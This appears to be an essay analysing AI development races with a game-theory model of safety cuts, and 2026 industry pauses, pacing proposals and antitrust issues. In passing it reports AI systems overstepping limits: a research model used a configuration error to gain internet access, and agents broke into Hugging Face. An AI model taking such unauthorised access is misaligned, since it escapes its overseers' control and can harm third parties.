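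A team that wins without causing a disaster gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. A team that loses to a successful competitor gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when μ is high, but a team can get ahead by skimping on safety when μ is low.

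Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the races the team would have won anyway, which are 1/*n* of the total. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

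If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks but seldom win. If all teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level in equilibrium is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a narrow lead therefore cuts its precautions heavily to stay in front.

The model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

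| Conditions | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum enmity (*e* = 1), skill matters a lot (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Moderate enmity (*e* = 0.5), skill matters little (μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, but the second row shows that more information does not always add danger. When enmity is fairly low and teams can gain a lot by taking risks, it is safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

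The model leaves out much of what happens between AI companies. It assumes a single race with one winner, whereas frontier developers release models every few months and several can profit at once. Its teams can't make agreements, and they know exactly how much danger each cut in safety adds. Real developers often don't know this and can learn it from a competitor's warning. The model's percentages therefore can't be used to estimate the actual risk, but the leader's behaviour is plausible. A company that learns that a competitor is two weeks behind has more reason to rush its tests than one that thinks it is six months ahead.

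### Which findings to share

In the model, "information" means knowledge of who is ahead. A developer should therefore share findings about danger more freely than findings about its position. It can tell competitors about a jailbreak, a flaw in a test environment or a way to detect deception without revealing how advanced its next system is. It has more reason to withhold the dates of its training runs, its scores on tests of general ability, and its estimate of its lead.

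Findings about dangerous capabilities are difficult to share because a single finding can reveal both a safety risk and a developer's progress. If OpenAI told Google that an unreleased model could break into hardened networks, Google would know what to test for and also how far OpenAI had got. OpenAI could share the test and a general warning but leave out the score and the planned release date. It could give the full result to a government institute, which could then decide whom to warn.

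OpenAI has proposed shared limits on capability, with perplexity as the main measure. The company has promised to publish its own figures even though they are commercially sensitive, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Developers need a common measure to keep to a common limit, but regular publication would also let each of them track its competitors' progress closely. Publishing only whether a model has crossed the limit would reveal less.

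Secrecy has a cost too. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that it can get in the way of the trust that an agreement needs. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield develop this point in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argue that developers' incentives are not fixed, and list five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Each one changes a number in the two-developer game:

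- **High trust** raises *p*, the chance that the competitor holds.
- **Shared upside** raises the 4 that each gets when both hold.
- **Low exposure** raises the 0 for a developer that holds alone.
- **Low advantage** lowers the 3 or 5 for a lone releaser.
- **Shared downside** lowers the 2 that each gets when both release.

Askell and her co-authors want companies to judge the chances of cooperation accurately, work together on research, and open more of their development to oversight. These proposals fit the race model if companies are careful about what they reveal, because evidence that a competitor takes safety seriously raises *p*, but evidence that it is about to catch up makes a company more tempted to release alone.

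### Conditional pauses and the call for pacing

Anthropic's safety policy shows why a competitor can't always count on a conditional promise. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped this promise in version 3.0 of the policy, and Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The condition makes sense for Anthropic, because a company that is far ahead loses less by pausing alone. But if two companies adopted the same condition and were level, neither would have to pause.

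In June Anthropic explained its reluctance to stop alone. It said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing, according to the newspaper Dawn. A meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers, along with rules on what would start and end it and who would oversee it.

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in every frontier company, then common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators.

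Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. He also said that OpenAI now writes a safety case before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make its models much more capable. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* quotes him as saying "we do not mean 'stopping'". A competitor that took "pacing" to mean that OpenAI would stop releasing models would have misunderstood him.

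Musk first replied, "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities out of public products, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but do little about Amodei's first concern, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

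Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not endorse the call. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports his argument that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. In terms of the game, he thinks releasing an unsafe model has a poor payoff even if nobody else releases. He is probably right about faults that customers notice, such as an assistant that deletes their files. But the companies that suffer when someone uses a model to break into their systems are often not the developer's customers, so the market pressure to prevent these attacks is much weaker.

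Amodei's critics pointed out that a general slowdown would benefit Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. If everyone slows by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead, so a company further behind may value a joint delay less. If that company assigns a joint delay a payoff of 2.5 instead of 4, it should release in either game, however sure it is that Anthropic will hold back. Amodei's interest in keeping Anthropic ahead doesn't make his warning false, but it does make him a poor judge of how attractive his proposal looks to others.

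### What competitors did after the pauses

OpenAI seems to have announced its two-week August pause in reinforcement learning only after it had ended. Altman called for common safety standards at the same time. PYMNTS's headline, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's pace. OpenAI may have had reasons besides safety to consider slowing down. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September, when Altman told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with competitors, the company was short of computing power and had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company short of computing power loses less by pausing, and may resume when it gets more.

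The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. But OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. A competitor that had slowed its own training in response could have held back for three weeks after OpenAI resumed.

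Product launches continued throughout. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account from an outlet that names no author, gives the most complete list:

| Date in 2026 | Release |
|---|---|
| 22 September | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol minutes later |
| Mid-October to 18 November | Four Gemini 4 models from Google |
| 4 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot |
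| 9 November | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations only |

Three competitors released models in the weeks after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. This is weak evidence that they would ignore a request to hold back, since OpenAI had acted on a fault in its own model and they may not have found the same fault in theirs. Anthropic's launch of Opus 5.5 is stronger evidence, because it came ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in an essay. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, told CNBC. Anyone who used the essay to predict Anthropic's release dates would have got them wrong.

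By December Anthropic had gone further on its own. It had announced a pause in releases and a six-week training delay on 30 November, and it was also waiting 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable successors. Safety work was exempt from this wait. Amodei still thought that stopping AI development was infeasible and undesirable, but he now wanted legislation to limit AI's role in building its successors. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports his view that only a law can ensure wide compliance.

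A competitor would have trouble confirming Anthropic's training delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Smaller-scale research also continues, and Amodei admits it will make up for some of the lost time. The best evidence of the delay is Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October, which had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble, even this critic believes Anthropic postponed something.

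It is also uncertain how much the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors reward restraint. WPXI also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, the company may still be progressing faster than it did in 2025, even with a six-week delay.

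OpenAI responded the same day with its proposal for shared limits, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, recalled that the September pause had been a real competitive disadvantage and that OpenAI could not know whether others were following comparable standards. As Diario TI points out, the proposal names no one to check compliance and sets no penalty for a breach. It therefore lacks both features that would make holding back worthwhile in the second game. By 3 December, no competitor appears to have announced a delay matching Anthropic's.

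So far, competitors have matched each other on commitments that barely delay a launch, such as those involving the evaluators and the White House Accord. A developer planning to delay in late 2026 would have no example of a competitor holding back a comparable model because another developer had done so. It could still put *p* above two thirds for a particular competitor, but it would need specific evidence, such as a signed commitment or an unresolved fault in that competitor's model.

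### Antitrust law

Two companies that agree on a release date to get better evidence of each other's intentions could break the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a court could treat an agreement to slow development as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. It adds that existing statutes only partially protect joint research.

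Exchanging safety findings is easier to defend than agreeing to delay releases. If Anthropic tells Google about a jailbreak, Google can fix its model and launch whenever it likes, and customers get a safer product and just as many choices. If the companies agree that neither will launch before March, customers cannot buy a new model in January, and neither company has to worry about losing them to the other. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose. He thought the companies would have done better to emphasise joint safety protocols, with slower releases as a by-product.

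David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, takes a more favourable view, arguing that agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition and that the law already protects restrictions that are secondary to a legitimate joint project. Companies can also break the law by agreeing to do too little for safety. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to go beyond the legal minimum. AI companies that set a common safety standard should therefore leave each other free to exceed it.

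OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to disagree about whether they needed an exemption. Claims Journal reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for one in September and compared the companies' safety work to cooperation between airlines. Anthropic's Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". They may have had different conversations in mind, since Amodei also wanted limits on the rate of progress. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown.

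Officials gave little encouragement to AI companies seeking an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that in his personal opinion everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that request regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, thought that existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller likewise sees more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests.

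The closest official guidance is a 2014 statement on sharing information about cyber threats, in which the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed exchanges of technical information are unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns that the statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development, capabilities or release timing. The Justice Department was reportedly considering an update but does not appear to have published one by early December. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether slower rollouts needed special protection.

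A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect the sharing of information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in September that Congress had added it to the annual defence bill. As described, it would not cover a joint delay.

Private lawsuits are a further risk. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI have faced one since 18 September over an alleged pact to slow development. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a commentary credited to ChatGPT, predicts the plaintiffs will struggle to show that consumers have already suffered measurable harm. Even a weak suit can make lawyers nervous about emails between competitors.

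Developers can reduce the legal risk by sharing technical findings but not launch plans, and by each recording its own reasons for any delay. A public offer to wait "if Google waits" is riskier than a statement that a model will not launch until it passes a named test, because the offer sounds like a proposed deal. The statement about a test also gives competitors a better basis for predicting the launch, provided that outsiders can confirm the result. Companies that want to agree on timing can describe the proposed agreement to the Justice Department in advance and ask for its view through the business-review process.
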